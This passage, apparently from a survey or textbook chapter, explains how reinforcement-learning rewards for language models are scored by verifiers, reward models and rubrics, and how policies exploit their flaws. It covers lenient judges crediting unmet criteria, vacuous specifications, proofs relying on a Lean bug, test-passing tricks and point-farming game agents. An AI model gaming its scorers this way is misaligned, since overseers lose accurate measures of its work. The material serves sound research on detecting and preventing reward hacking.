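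Booth and colleagues also report that 15 of 22 participants (68%) overfitted their rewards. They counted a reward as overfitted if one of the participant's earlier rewards did clearly better with at least one of three standard algorithms. This test makes overfitting easy to find, because participants tried about four rewards on average and the required margin was only 2% of the maximum score. The finding that 53% failed to express the task is stronger because it does not depend on chance variation in training, but it comes from one small task and a one-hour session.

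Knox and colleagues consider it appropriate to tune a reward when the designer is adjusting a separate shaping term, or when a policy's behaviour has revealed something about what the designer wants. In other cases, changing the reward to help the learner changes the task it is supposed to solve.

### Rewards written by language models

Language models can now do much of this trial and error. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) describes several approaches. Eureka (2024) has GPT-4 write rewards as program code for tasks such as controlling a robot, then tests hundreds of candidates in simulation and develops new versions. CARD (2025) refines the code using feedback from training and checks of which attempts the reward scores higher. These checks resemble Knox and colleagues' comparison between a crash and a parked car.

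A search like Eureka's needs a way to choose the best candidate reward. If the designer has a reliable but sparse measure of success, a language model can write denser rewards to help the learner succeed. If that measure is wrong, as the CoastRunners score was, the search will favour rewards that produce the wrong behaviour.

Testing many candidates also increases the effect of luck on the best score, as in the earlier example of choosing the best of twenty classifiers. Fresh tests would give a fair estimate of the winner's success rate, but the developer would have to train new policies to find out whether the reward works with another algorithm or discount.

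Researchers have begun to check generated rewards as well as produce them. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* describes specific ways these rewards misstate the task and proposes lightweight diagnostics for finding the errors while the model refines the code. *RHyVE* (2026) treats each generated reward as a hypothesis to verify, taking into account the learner's competence and phase of training. This fits Booth and colleagues' results, since a reward that helps a beginner may not suit a learner that can already do most of the task. If developers change the reward between phases, though, they need a fixed measure of success to tell whether the policy has improved or the scoring has become easier.

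## Verifiers, reward models and rubrics as scorers

Video games have a built-in score, but mathematics answers, computer programs and medical advice do not, so developers have to build a procedure to score them. If there is a right answer or a test to run, they usually choose a verifier, which checks the result automatically and returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. If people can only say which of two responses they prefer, developers can train a reward model to predict those preferences. A rubric breaks quality into written criteria, and a language model judges the response against them.

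A verifier can make two kinds of error. It can pass a wrong result (a false acceptance), which training then treats as a success, or fail a correct one (a false rejection).

### Matching answers

An answer matcher finds the final answer in a response, puts it into a standard form, for instance by removing spaces, and checks whether it equals a stored reference answer. Its developers supply the reference answers and the rules for deciding when two expressions are equal. A model-based verifier replaces those rules with a language model, which reads the reference answer and the response and gives a verdict.

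*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) gives an example of each error. One question asked for the probability that exactly four of seven islands have treasure, if each has it with probability 1/5. The reference answer was 448/15625. The model answered 0.028672, which is exactly equal, but a rule-based checker expected a fraction and rejected the answer. Another question asked for 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … + 99 − 100, which is −50. The model wrote out a different sum and a row of empty answer boxes, and a language model judge accepted the response.

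On 500 problems, the rule-based checker rejected 52 correct responses and accepted no incorrect ones. The language model rejected 81 correct responses and accepted 168 incorrect ones. Those 168 are 33.6% of all the responses, so they must be a larger share of the incorrect ones.

Rule-based checkers show the same pattern in a larger test. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, ran three popular checkers on answers to questions from four mathematics data sets. More than 99% of the answers the checkers passed were correct, but they rejected 14% of correct answers on average, and 22% on one of the harder sets. They missed equivalences such as 3 hours and 180 minutes. On general science questions, they rejected more than 40% of correct answers. The researchers used GPT-4o to label which answers were correct, and its labels closely matched those of two people on a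 sample of 1,000.

False rejections also became more common as the models improved, because only the stronger models solved the complex problems whose answers the rules handled badly. A checker that works well at the start of training may therefore deny rewards to more correct answers as training continues.

Many false rejections have trivial causes. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote about 5,000 reference answers without changing their mathematical meaning, so any rejection was an error. Four checker set-ups accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. Two of these, both configurations of the same software library, disagreed about half the time. In the library's default configuration, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures, and adding a full stop to a correct answer could be enough to have it rejected.

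Real responses do not contain these variations in the same proportions, so Xin's figures are better evidence of which forms cause errors than of how often correct answers go unrewarded in training. *TinyV* (2025) found that the main cause was instead ordinary words in the model's answer or the reference.

Xin also found a false acceptance that an average error rate would not show. One set-up treated two numbers as equal if they differed by no more than 0.01%. It rejected 5,001 when the answer was 5,000, but it accepted 10,001 when the answer was 10,000, and it would accept any off-by-one error on larger answers. That tolerance makes sense for rounded decimals, but not for counting problems, which need an exact answer.

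More rules will not settle every case because, as *AutoVerifier* (2026) points out, whether two answers are equivalent can depend on assumptions in the question. For example, 0.33 is a correct way to write one third if the question asks for two decimal places, but not if it asks for the exact value.

Developers can combine rules with a language model by having the model recheck only the answers that the rules reject. Huang and colleagues did this with a small model, which recovered some of the correct answers the rules had wrongly rejected while keeping precision above 98%. A policy trained with the combined verifier averaged 57.3% on mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0% for rules alone, but training took about 26% longer.

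Some language models used for this second opinion accept answers that contain no mathematics. In the same study, Qwen2.5-Math-7B accepted wrong answers made of empty symbols, such as a lone opening bracket, 29.7% of the time. xVerify-3B, which was trained to give a verdict without first writing out its reasoning, accepted about 1% or less of the wrong answers for each of six representative tricks. These false acceptances are more worrying than a few random mistakes because a policy can learn to produce whatever triggers them.

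Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors and found that rule-based matchers mostly err by rejecting correct responses, and language-model judges mostly by accepting wrong ones. Exceptions include a mathematics reward model that accepted 2.0% of wrong responses but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. They conclude that which type of error is more common depends on what a checker tests and who built it, so developers have to measure both error rates for the checker they plan to use.

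### Running tests and checking proofs

Unit tests run the submitted program on chosen inputs and check the outputs. They do not need a reference program, but their developers have to supply the inputs and the expected results. Suppose a program should return the largest number in a list, and the tests expect 3 for the list 3, 1, 2 and 5 for the list 5, 4. A program that always returns the first number would pass both tests, but it would fail a third test that expects 2 for the list 1, 2.

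Too few tests lead to false acceptances, and tests for behaviour the task never specified lead to false rejections. For example, a test might require −1 for an empty list when the instructions do not say what to return for one. Asking a language model to write more tests can replace false acceptances with false rejections. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which 61.9% of the tests a language model wrote to repair weak test suites were defective and rejected the known correct solution.

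Proof checkers seem to avoid both problems, but they can accept a proof of the wrong statement. In Lean, a language for writing mathematics in a form that a computer can check, a program called the kernel verifies every step of a proof. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) explains that this establishes only that the proof proves the formal statement. Someone has to translate the original problem into that statement, and the translation may be wrong.

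Some translation mistakes come from arithmetic. In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers never goes below zero, so 2 − 3 = 0, and dividing by zero gives zero. A translator who forgets this may turn a true theorem into a false one, and the checker will then reject every attempt to prove it. A translator may also leave out part of the question, for instance by asking for a proof of an inequality but not for the cases where the two sides are equal. The checker then accepts an incomplete solution.

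Contradictory assumptions are worse, because any statement can be proved from a contradiction. One problem in an earlier version of the benchmark CombiBench assumed that no number below N was a period of some sequence, although it was easy to prove in Lean that such a period existed. A policy could therefore "prove" the theorem without doing any of the intended mathematics.

*Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a simple check for this, which replaces the theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and runs the proof again. If the proof still works, it never depended on the conclusion, most likely because the assumptions contradict each other. The check was prompted by a statement about the zeros of the Fresnel integrals. The statement had passed as faithful to the original when translated back into ordinary language, but two of its assumptions could not both be true.

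Software bugs can also let invalid proofs pass. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe a bug in older versions of Lean that made a command report success without the usual kernel check. At least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a theorem-proving model, relied on the bug.

### SpecRL and answers that are correct but empty

An answer can pass a formal check because it has no content. *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) faced this problem in training language models to write specifications for existing programs. A specification states what a program guarantees, and other parts of the software rely on it. The programs were in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier that proves whether a program meets its specification. Every program meets the specification "true", so a model rewarded only for passing the verifier could write that each time.

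SpecRL therefore also tests what a specification rules out. It runs the program on an input and replaces the output with one the program could not have produced. A good specification should reject this wrong output. A language model chooses the inputs and the wrong outputs, but the true outputs come from running the program.

The paper's example is a program that returns the largest number in a list, or −1 if the list is empty. A weak specification covers only non-empty lists and requires the result to be at least as large as every number in the list. A stronger one also requires the result to be in the list and allows empty lists, but it doesn't usefully constrain the result for them.

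| Input | Wrong output | Weak specification | Stronger specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 14 | Accepts | Rejects |
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 100 | Accepts | Rejects |
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 3 | Rejects | Rejects |
| Empty list | 99 | Accepts | Accepts |
| Share rejected | | 0.25 | 0.75 |

A response earns 0.05 if it contains usable code, another 0.15 if the code compiles and another 0.30 if Dafny verifies it. Only a verified response can earn up to 0.50 more, in proportion to the share of wrong outputs its specification rejects. The weak specification scores 0.625 and the stronger one 0.875. Adding to the stronger one that an empty list gives −1 would raise its score to 1.

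By this formula alone, the specification "true" would earn 0.50, while a serious attempt that compiled but failed verification would earn 0.20. The model could then settle on vacuous specifications early in training and take a long time to find anything better. SpecRL prevents this by giving vacuous specifications 0. It also gives 0 to responses that change the program or tell Dafny to assume something instead of proving it.

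After reinforcement learning, the largest model the researchers trained, with 7 billion parameters, wrote specifications that verified 10.4% of the time on a difficult test set, nearly double the earlier rate. Its specifications rejected 24.3% of the wrong outputs, up from 18.2%. In a separate experiment with a smaller model, removing the verification stage from the reward produced specifications that rejected more wrong outputs but verified even less often than before reinforcement learning.

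A finite set of wrong outputs can still miss a gap in a specification. The score also measures how well the specification matches the existing program, not how well it matches what the programmer wanted. If the program has a bug, the specification with the highest score will describe the buggy behaviour as correct.

### Reward models and the Bradley–Terry formula

No test can establish which of two apologies is kinder, but people can usually say which they prefer. A reward model learns a scoring rule from many such comparisons. It takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number, r. Developers normally build one by training a pretrained language model to output this number instead of text.

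The training data contain no scores, only choices. The Bradley–Terry formula connects the two by giving the probability that a labeller prefers response A to response B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 2.0 and B a score of 0.8. The difference is 1.2, so the predicted probability that a labeller prefers A is 1/(1 + 0.301) = 0.77. If the labeller chooses A, the loss is −log 0.77 = 0.26, and training pushes the scores apart with a strength of 1 − 0.77 = 0.23. If the labeller chooses B, the loss is 1.46, and training pushes them towards each other with a strength of 0.77.

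A reward model trained on preferences uses the same cross-entropy loss as supervised classification, with the preferred response as the label. The policy still learns from ratings of its own attempts, but the scorer learns from labelled examples. Those examples need to be similar to the responses it will score.

The formula depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to both changes nothing. A score of 2.0 therefore has no meaning on its own, and a response that scores higher than a response to a different prompt isn't necessarily better. GRPO subtracts the average reward for each prompt, which removes any constant difference between prompts.

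The size of the difference between two answers' rewards reflects how much labellers agree, not how much better one answer is. If 75% of labellers prefer answer A to answer B, the best-fitting difference is log(0.75/0.25) = 1.10, and if 90% prefer A, it is 2.20. Nearly everyone might prefer a letter without a spelling mistake, while only 75% prefer a medical answer without a dangerous error, because the error is harder to notice. The reward model would then learn a larger difference for the spelling mistake than for the dangerous error.

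When preferences form a cycle, like those of the three raters in the earlier example, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three responses the same score. It therefore predicts that either response in a pair has a 50% chance of being preferred, although two of the three raters prefer the same one in each comparison.

The instructions to labellers largely define the goal. Suppose response A is short and accurate, while response B is more thorough but contains a small mistake. Labellers told to put accuracy first will choose A, but labellers told to choose the more useful answer may choose B. If they do, the policy will get the opposite reward, even though the responses and the formula are the same. When a language model makes the comparisons, as for DeepSeek-R1, its prompt replaces these instructions.

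A reward model can also learn to predict preferences from the wrong features. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists response length, formatting quirks and labeller biases among the superficial features that reward models tend to overfit. If the better answers in the training data are usually longer, length helps to predict the label, and the loss does not distinguish it from quality. The CoinRun agent failed to distinguish the coin from the end of the level for the same reason.

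### Writing and summing a rubric

A rubric makes the reasons explicit. Gunjal and colleagues had language models write one for each of about 40,000 medical and science prompts, using a reference answer as a guide. Each rubric contained 7 to 20 criteria marked Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall. A judge, also a language model, decided whether a response met each criterion. The reward was

reward = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) / (sum of all the weights).

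The researchers gave Essential criteria a weight of 1.0, Important 0.7, Optional 0.3 and Pitfall 0.9. They worded pitfalls as things to avoid, so a response earned the weight by avoiding the mistake. An ordinary verifier is a rubric with one criterion.

A rubric for a question about a child's fever could list recommending aspirin as a pitfall, because aspirin can cause a rare but dangerous illness in children.

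| Criterion | Weight | Response A | Response B | Response C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists signs that the child needs a doctor | 1.0 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Explains how the dose depends on weight | 0.7 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Suggests plenty to drink | 0.3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Avoids recommending aspirin | 0.9 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reward | | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.69 |

Response A leaves out the essential warning signs but scores as well as B, which includes them. Response C recommends aspirin and gets the highest score. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) calls this compensation, because a response can make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting easier ones. A designer can reduce compensation by grouping criteria and giving credit only if a response meets every criterion in the group. In *V-Rubrics* (2026), a confirmed pitfall cancels the credit for the answer and the other criteria, which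 would reduce C's score to 0.

*How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) distinguishes changing the criteria's weights from changing how the criteria are combined. Designers can set the weights by hand, learn them from preference data, derive them from correlations among the criteria or adjust them during training. *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026) uses one weight for hard rules and another for broader principles, and trains a small model to judge the criteria.

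Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single rating from 1 to 10. This produced the best results overall, although a single rating makes it harder to see which criteria a response failed. The table shows scores on part of HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors. The last three rows used the single-rating method.

| What the judge had during training | HealthBench score |
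|---|---|
| The response only | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

A reference answer or a rubric alone added about 8 points, and a rubric based on a reference answer added 12. However, GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and the final evaluation, so some of the gain may come from responses that suit that judge. The researchers also found relative improvements of up to 7% on a multiple-choice science test that depends much less on a judge.

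GPT-4o-mini is a lenient judge. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared several judges with the majority vote of three stronger models. The percentages are shares of all judgements, not just those on criteria that a response failed.

| Judge | Wrongly credited, medicine | Wrongly denied, medicine | Wrongly credited, science | Wrongly denied, science |
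|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.4% | 3.0% | 4.1% | 2.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8% | 3.2% | 5.5% | 2.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3% | 6.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1% | 1.0% | 31.0% | 1.5% |

Each of the three stronger models agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another, though none is a perfect standard.

Mahmoud and colleagues examined about 53,000 wrongly credited criteria from their training runs. In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the response met only some of them. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the response only implied or left out. In the remaining 29%, the judge accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic in place of the specific point. For example, a judge might accept "watch the child closely" when the criterion required a list of warning signs. The proportions were similar for weak and strong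 judges, which suggests that splitting compound criteria and asking for exact statements would help both.

Even a perfect judge would score only what the rubric covers. The fever rubric, for example, does not penalise an invented fact or a ten-page answer. When the researchers trained a policy with a strong judge, the policy's answers scored higher on the rubric, but judges without the rubric preferred the original model's answers.

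### Scoring the outcome or each step

Most of these scorers have so far rated a finished result, which is called outcome scoring. Process scoring rates the individual steps behind it. Suppose a model simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes and gets 1/4. The answer is right, but the same method turns 13/39 into 1/9, when the correct answer is 1/3. An outcome scorer gives the first solution full marks, while a process scorer should mark the crossing-out as wrong. As Gupta and Joshi note, the full marks are a false acceptance only if the designer wants valid reasoning and not just right answers.

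In *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback*, Uesato and colleagues (2022) compared feedback on reasoning steps with feedback on final answers. The two led to similar rates of wrong final answers on school mathematics problems, but getting the reasoning right as well required feedback on the steps or a reward model that imitated it.

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman and colleagues (2023) collected about 800,000 human labels for individual steps in solutions to harder problems. They trained a reward model on these labels and used it to choose the best of many solutions to each problem. It chose a correct solution for 78% of problems, compared with 72% for a reward model trained on outcomes. They only tested choosing between finished solutions, so the experiment did not show that a policy would learn better from step scores.

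Step scores are attractive for training because they can show which step caused a failure, but the labels are hard to get. An easier method is to continue a solution many times from a given step and count how often it reaches the right answer. However, this measures whether a step leads to the right answer, not whether the step is valid. It would give the invalid step of crossing out the sixes a high score, because every continuation would start from 1/4.

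Most open reasoning models now train on outcome scores from a verifier, as DeepSeek-R1-Zero did. Reward models that score individual steps are still used, but they can reward a proof's style more than its logic. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which 43% of the reward a policy had gained from such a model disappeared when researchers rephrased its responses. They also describe using the step scorer only when every attempt at a question fails. The outcome scores are then identical and GRPO would make no update from them, so step scores can add information without overriding the verifier's score for a correct answer.

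### What each scorer leaves unmeasured

| Scorer | What developers supply | What it leaves unmeasured |
|---|---|---|
| Answer matcher | Reference answers and rules for equality | The reasoning, and whether the reference is right |
| Model-based verifier | Reference answers and a language model | The reasoning, if it compares only final answers |
| Unit tests | Inputs and expected outputs | Behaviour on other inputs, and qualities such as readability |
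| Proof checker | A formal statement and a logical system | Whether the statement matches the original problem |
| SpecRL's reward | A working program and altered outputs | Whether the program does what its user wanted |
| Reward model | Comparisons and instructions to labellers | Anything labellers failed to notice, and how much a difference matters |
| Rubric with a judge | Criteria, weights and a language model | Qualities missing from the list |
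| Step scorer | Labels for steps, or repeated continuations | With continuations, whether a step that leads to the right answer is valid |

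## What optimisation does to an imperfect score

A proxy is a score that developers use in place of the goal, usually because the goal is too hard or too expensive to measure. A test suite is a proxy for working software, and a reward model is a proxy for what people prefer. In reward hacking, a policy raises the proxy score through behaviour that does not advance the goal or even harms it.

A proxy score can rise while the results get worse. Suppose a coding agent makes 100 attempts before training and 100 after. Some incorrect attempts pass (false acceptances), but no correct attempts fail (false rejections).

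| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that pass | 60 | 80 |
| Share of passes that are accepted errors | 10% | 40% |
| Accepted errors | 6 | 32 |
| Correct results | 54 | 48 |

The pass rate rises from 60% to 80%, but the agent produces six fewer correct results. With 80 passes, it would have produced more correct results than before only if accepted errors made up less than 32.5% of those passes. The training log shows only the rise in the pass rate, because it records both accepted errors and correct results as passes.

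### How rarely a proxy is safe

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when optimising a proxy could make a policy worse. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′),

where J is a policy's expected return. Switching from π to π′ would then raise the proxy and lower the true return. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable.

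Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the reward counts only the attic, the robot scores higher for cleaning the attic than for cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer the two rooms. If the reward counts the attic and the bedroom, this cannot happen. The uncounted kitchen is worth only 1, which can cancel a difference in reward but not reverse it.

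Even this proxy becomes hackable once the robot can act at random. If it cleans the attic half the time and does nothing else, it averages 0.5 on both measures. If it always cleans only the kitchen, it gets 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward, so the worse policy scores higher on the proxy.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, in general, a proxy is unhackable over the set of all policies, including random ones, only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards rates all policies the same. The argument is simplest for policies that can choose at random how to behave for a whole attempt. Suppose one policy is best on both measures, another is worst on both, and a third is 30% of the way from worst to best in true return but 60% of the way on the proxy. A mixture that uses the best policy 45% of the time and the worst policy otherwise is 45% of the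 way on both measures, so it is better than the third policy in true return but worse on the proxy.

The result still holds if we consider only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy, or only policies that are almost deterministic. It no longer holds if we consider only a finite list of policies. As long as the policies on the list don't all behave alike, there is always an unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward in a non-trivial way.

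The theorem is less alarming than it sounds because the definition counts any reversal, however small or unlikely to arise in training. A reward for washing dishes counts as hackable partly because a robot that solved climate change instead would score badly. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition may be too strict and that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking. They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which optimising a flawed proxy led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. They recommend using learned rewards to find a policy in a safe setting, then validating it before deployment.

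### Why more optimisation widens the gap

Training increases the frequency of whatever passes. Suppose honest attempts at a hard task pass half the time, and only when they are correct. A trick that produces wrong results passes 95% of the time, but the policy at first uses it in only 2% of attempts. In each round, the developer keeps the attempts that pass and trains the policy to reproduce them in the same proportions. The odds that the policy uses the trick then rise by a factor of 0.95/0.5 = 1.9 per round.

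| Rounds of training | Attempts that use the trick | Pass rate | Correct results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 51% | 49% |
| 3 | 12% | 56% | 44% |
| 6 | 49% | 72% | 26% |
| 10 | 93% | 92% | 4% |

After three rounds the damage is small and easy to miss. In practice, attempts that don't use the trick usually also improve during training, so the true result may rise for a while before it falls. As these attempts improve, the trick gives less of an advantage.

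A gap also opens when the scorer's errors are just random noise. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, analyse a proxy equal to the true quality X plus independent noise Z. If both are normally distributed with a mean of 0, the expected quality of a response with a given score is

score × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

With a variance of 1 for quality and 0.25 for noise, the multiplier is 0.8. Responses that score 1 have an average quality of 0.8, and those that score 3 average 2.4. The overstatement grows from 0.2 to 0.6 because choosing high scores partly means choosing errors that happen to be positive, as in the earlier example of the best of twenty classifiers. But average quality still rises with the score, so this kind of noise cannot explain why results get worse.

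Optimisation can make results worse when it leads the policy to produce responses unlike those the scorer judged accurately. For example, a reward model trained on answers of up to a page may learn to favour length and then rate a ten-page answer above a one-page answer, even though readers would not. Gao and colleagues expect this to be the main reason that true quality falls in their experiments.

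### Gao's overoptimisation curves

Measuring this decline with human judges would have required a great many comparisons, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the humans. They had this "gold" model compare pairs of responses, then trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the results. They generated 100,000 comparisons and kept 10% for validation. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and scored the policy's responses with the gold model.

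They used two methods of optimisation. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n responses and the proxy picks the one it rates highest, without any change to the policy. The other method was reinforcement learning with PPO. To measure how far each method moved from the starting policy, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(new probability / old probability) over the new policy's responses. For best-of-n, this is log n − (n − 1)/n. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold reward closely followed

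best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d).

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. The α term describes the initial gain, and the β term describes how quickly further optimisation undoes it. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to 0 at twice that distance. For example, with α = 1 and β = 0.25:

| Distance d | Responses to choose from | Gain in gold reward |
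|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 148 | 1.00 |
| 3 | about 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | about 24 million | 0 |

With these values, choosing from 22,000 responses works no better than choosing from six, although the proxy score keeps rising. The reinforcement learning curve peaks where log d = α/β − 1 and returns to 0 at about 2.7 times that value of d.

The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 responses, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

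Larger proxies had smaller β, so true quality fell more slowly. More comparisons also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 learned very little. Using four times as many comparisons helped, whereas repeating the same ones four times did not. Larger policies started with a higher gold reward and gained less, but their gold reward peaked at almost the same distance. The researchers tried only two policy sizes, so this is weak evidence about much larger ones.

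Developers often add a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the policy moves away from its starting point. In these experiments, the penalty had the same effect on gold reward as stopping early. It did not improve the gold reward at a given distance from the starting point, though Gao and colleagues caution that this may depend on the training settings.

A developer can also collect new comparisons as the policy changes. If the developer covers the same total distance d in k equal stages and trains a new proxy before each, the formula predicts an extra gain of βd log k. This assumes that α and β stay the same and that distances add across stages. The researchers did not test these assumptions.

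The experiments also leave out mistakes by human labellers, because the gold model's judgements are correct by definition. Labellers can prefer a response that only looks right, and even a proxy that predicts their choices perfectly will then score that response too highly.

### What later work changed

Developers can also train a policy on comparisons directly, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that these methods overoptimise too. Using GPT-4's judgements in place of the true reward, it found that Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results well. But a quadratic curve in d, like the one for best-of-n, fitted about equally well. The evidence that true reward rises and then falls is therefore stronger than the evidence for the logarithm in Gao's formula. Correcting for response length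 did not prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

Gao and colleagues had no clear formula for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. In their model, the true rewards of possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the gain cannot exceed

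σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The data limit arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and reveal nothing about the rest. A policy can do no better than pick the best relevant response among those 2M, and the expected best of N normal draws grows only like √(2 log N).

The data limit therefore rises slowly as comparisons are added. If p is 1, going from 600 to 300,000 raises it by only 37%. The formula also suggests how far to optimise. K should grow roughly like log(pM), because a smaller K wastes information in the comparisons and a larger one risks overoptimisation.

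To test this, the researchers used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold standard and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. The peak gold reward rose in line with √(log M). For the smallest proxy, this fit explained 99.2% of the variation in the peaks, compared with 99.0% for a fit in log M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. The evidence for slow growth is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the square root. The researchers only selected or reweighted responses that a fixed policy had already generated, and they did not train a policy or use human preferences. The rule for choosing K still needs testing in ordinary reinforcement learning.

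Their proof also shows that a fall in true reward is not inevitable. The proxy in the proof scores each response by its expected true reward, given the comparisons. Optimising this proxy harder eventually stops helping, but does not lower the true reward on average. The downward turn in Gao's curves must therefore have a cause beyond limited data, such as a reward model that gives high scores to unfamiliar responses without good evidence.

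### Wrong judgements and missing criteria

Mahmoud and colleagues designed their study of rubric-based training to separate two causes of misleading scores: mistakes by the judge and omissions from the rubric.

They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, on about 19,800 science prompts. In each field, they did one run with the lenient GPT-4o-mini as the judge and one with the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B, keeping all other settings the same. Every 25 steps, a panel of three stronger models graded the policy's answers to 300 test prompts. The panel used the same rubrics as the training judge, so any difference between their rewards came from how the judges applied the rubric.

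To see what the policy had just learned, the researchers calculated, at each check, what share of the criteria newly credited by the training judge since the last check the panel had unanimously rejected, weighting each criterion by its importance. They call this the exploitation rate. It is a cautious measure, because a credit does not count as wrong if even one panel member approves it.

| Training judge | Exploitation rate, medicine | Exploitation rate, science |
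|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Stayed between 15% and 21% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

With GPT-4o-mini, the training reward climbed steeply while the panel's reward rose much less and levelled off. By the end, the whole panel rejected about two-thirds of the new credits in medicine. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed a similar rise of about 25 points in medicine, so a larger policy did not fix the problem.

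With GPT-OSS-120B, the training and panel rewards stayed close. The policy still exploited some errors, but this did not increase during training. On HealthBench, the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B kept nearly all of its gain.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to decide when to stop training without using the panel. They showed the policy the rubric, had it write answers, and measured how much less likely it would have been to write them without the rubric. This difference shrinks as the policy learns to write such answers without seeing the rubric. In every run, it reached its best value within 100 steps of the panel's highest reward. With the weak judge, the training reward was useless for deciding when to stop because it kept rising until about the end. However, the panel's reward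 also uses the rubric, so this method would not detect a criterion missing from it.

To look for missing criteria, the researchers had the panel compare the medical policy's answers from before and after it was trained with GPT-OSS-120B. With the rubric, the panel's three models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts, but without it they preferred the original policy on 78.4%. They also rated five qualities and the answer as a whole from 1 to 7. The table shows the overall rating and the four qualities for which the researchers describe a change.

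| Rating without the rubric | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall | −1.02 |

The rubrics largely explain this pattern. About 90% of their weight went to criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Less than 9% went to criteria that check whether claims are true or penalise unwanted content. Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could go wrong. During training, the share of criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first kind and fell slightly for the second. Answers grew to 2.8 times their original length and contained more false claims.

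A better judge still helped with overall quality. The medical rating fell less than half as much with GPT-OSS-120B as with GPT-4o-mini, and the decline in science was much smaller still. But HealthBench gives about three-quarters of its weight to criteria that reward content, so the gains there may partly reflect the same bias.

The comparison without the rubric was not neutral either, because its instructions told the models to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. That is sensible for medical advice, but it makes the trained policy look worse than a simple request for the better answer might have. The researchers ran each configuration only once and did not test whether adding more penalties to the rubric would solve the problem. They still separate the two causes convincingly, because the same panel reversed its preference when they removed the rubric.

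### Flawed scores and loose environments

Even a correct score can produce unwanted behaviour if the environment allows something the designer never intended. In *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 cases from AI research, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) distinguish this problem from an incorrect score.

The score in the dungeon game NetHack is a flawed measure of success. The aim is to retrieve an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and return to the surface, but this happens so rarely that a learner rewarded only for it learns nothing. Developers therefore commonly use the game's score as the reward, which includes points for killing monsters and collecting gold. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters over and over. Like the boat in CoastRunners, they earned points through legitimate play without achieving the aim.

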